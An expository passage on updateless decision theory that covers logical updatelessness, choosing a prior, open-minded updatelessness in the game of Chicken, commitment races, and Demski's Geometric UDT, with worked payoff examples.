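In Dai's set-up, the mathematical intuition M supplies these probabilities. If the agent has had only a second to think, M may still assign "even" a probability of one half. She then pays even though Omega has told her the digit, because she doesn't update on that information. If she has had an hour, M may have computed the digit, in which case she refuses. Neither UDT 1.0 nor UDT 1.1 specifies how long she should think.

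One response is to choose a policy early and do most of the thinking later. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories*, an agent who is updateless about logic commits to a policy early in "logical time" (roughly the order in which she works things out) whenever this raises her expected utility. Even a predictor with little computing power can then predict what she will do. The commenter referred readers to UDT2, a proposed successor to UDT 1.1, and to a post by Demski on policy selection.

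Such an agent can still learn the digit. Her early policy might be to work it out if a quiz host asks for it, but to pay if Omega asks for money. Later calculations give her the right answer for the quiz, but they don't change the policy. She has to choose the policy after she has thought long enough to understand Omega's offer but before she learns the digit, and there is no general rule for when to do that.

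A commenter on Soto's post preferred an agent who ignores what she has observed but always uses what she has calculated, so she never has a reason to avoid thinking. She does badly when Omega uses a logical coin, but he accepted this because he saw no reason to expect many such cases. If they turned out to be common, she could commit herself beforehand.

Soto had three objections. Following the philosopher W. V. Quine, he doubted that there is a sharp boundary between learning facts about the world and working out facts of logic. He also argued that other agents might exploit an agent that updates on its calculations, and that such an agent would have to choose its commitments before thinking much, and so might choose bad ones. The commenter replied to the first objection that once we specify a prior over universes and a channel through which observations arrive, everything else counts as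 calculation. That seems enough to define the agent, but it doesn't protect the agent from exploitation or hasty commitments.

Stastny doubted that anyone has a compelling reason to ignore a mathematical fact that they have always known. A reader defended doing so as a kind of bargain. Suppose Ada knows that the digit is odd, Una doesn't know, and Eve is an imaginary agent who knows that it is even. Ada has no reason to deal with Eve, who couldn't exist. But Una can't rule Eve out, and Ada has reason to coordinate with Una, so Ada may follow the policy that Una would choose on behalf of all three. This explains how Ada could pay, but only if she already has a reason to keep a bargain with someone who knows less than she does.

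### Starting from a bad prior

Demski writes in the summary on LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* page (last edited in May 2026) that UDT "in some senses, does not learn". A UDT agent's policy can still depend on what she observes. Suppose Omega offers her the ordinary mugging every day, and her prior gives a 99% chance that the coin is fair and a 1% chance that it has tails on both sides. She can decide in advance what to do after n tails in a row.

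```
Value of paying on tails after n tails in a row:
  Fair coin:         0.99 × (1/2)ⁿ × $4,950  =  $4,900.50 / 2ⁿ
  Two-tailed coin:   0.01 × (−$100)          =  −$1
```

The gain exceeds the loss until n reaches 13. If the coin has two tails, she pays for 13 days and then stops, much as if she had learned what the coin was like. But if her prior gives the two-tailed coin zero probability, she pays every day for as long as she lives. An updateful agent with the same prior would lose nothing here, since she never pays.

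It isn't obvious which prior an agent should use. She could use her beliefs from an earlier time, but few adults would want to live by a policy they had chosen as children. There may also be no time when she knew the rules of Omega's game but not the digit. She would then have to construct a prior that nobody ever held, and UDT doesn't specify how.

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin studied an agent whose prior leaves something out. Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. One driver, Alice, faces an opponent who predicts her policy perfectly and moves first. She gets 0 if she dares and the opponent swerves, −1 if she swerves and the opponent dares, and −10 if both dare. Against an opponent who responds sensibly to her policy, she should always dare, because the opponent will foresee this and swerve.

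But some opponents may be "crazy" and dare whatever she does. If the chance of meeting one is p, always daring has an expected payoff of −10p. Swerving whenever the opponent dares has a payoff of −1, because a sensible opponent will then dare as well. So she should always dare if p is below 1/10. If p is higher, she should swerve whenever the opponent dares.

Suppose Alice has never considered that her opponent might be crazy until she sees him dare. If she is "closed-minded", she keeps to her old policy and dares. If she is "open-minded", she asks what probability she should have given to crazy opponents at the outset and follows the policy that would then have been best. If she decides that probability is one half, daring is worth −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves.

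A sensible opponent can take advantage of this. He knows that seeing him dare will put the idea into her head, so he dares, and she gets −1 where a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the policy that looks best by her improved prior and avoid this kind of exploitation. They favour following the policy. For Alice, the unexploitable alternative is to keep daring, which is worth −5 by her own revised estimate.

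Macé and colleagues fear that early advanced AI systems might commit themselves before they have thought of everything that matters. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out her steering wheel wins, which gives an agent a reason to commit early, but if both drivers do it, they crash. Similarly, in the ultimatum game, if the proposer has committed to offering $1 and the responder to refusing anything below $5, neither gets anything. Dai's 2023 list includes this race to commit, which he thought extended into logical time, and he wrote there that he was no longer sure UDT was on the right track.

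In response to Soto's post, Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents have no reason to fear information. They respond to it as their past selves would have wanted, so they never need to stay ignorant. Soto agreed, but he was concerned with how an agent decides, from the prior alone, which information to respond to. A player who lets her action depend on what the other player does can avoid a crash, but the other can also exploit her. How far she should let it depend on the other player is determined by her prior, so updateless players with different priors may end up in conflict. Soto didn't expect greater intelligence to solve this automatically, since a smarter player also faces smarter opponents.

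In *Geometric UDT* (November 2025), Demski tried to make open-minded updatelessness precise by treating the hypotheses in an agent's prior as parties to a negotiation. If they fail to agree, the agent acts updatefully. Otherwise, the agent follows the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback, which is John Nash's rule for bargaining between people.

Suppose the hypotheses are "the digit is odd" and "the digit is even". Paying Omega would leave "odd" $100 worse off than the fallback, so the two can't agree on it and the agent refuses. If she also expects a second offer with odd and even reversed, she pays in both, because doing so gains each hypothesis $9,900. If she instead has a single hypothesis under which the digit is equally likely to be odd or even, she pays without needing a second offer, because paying has an expected gain of $4,950. Her choice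 therefore depends on how she divides her prior into hypotheses, as well as on the probabilities in it.
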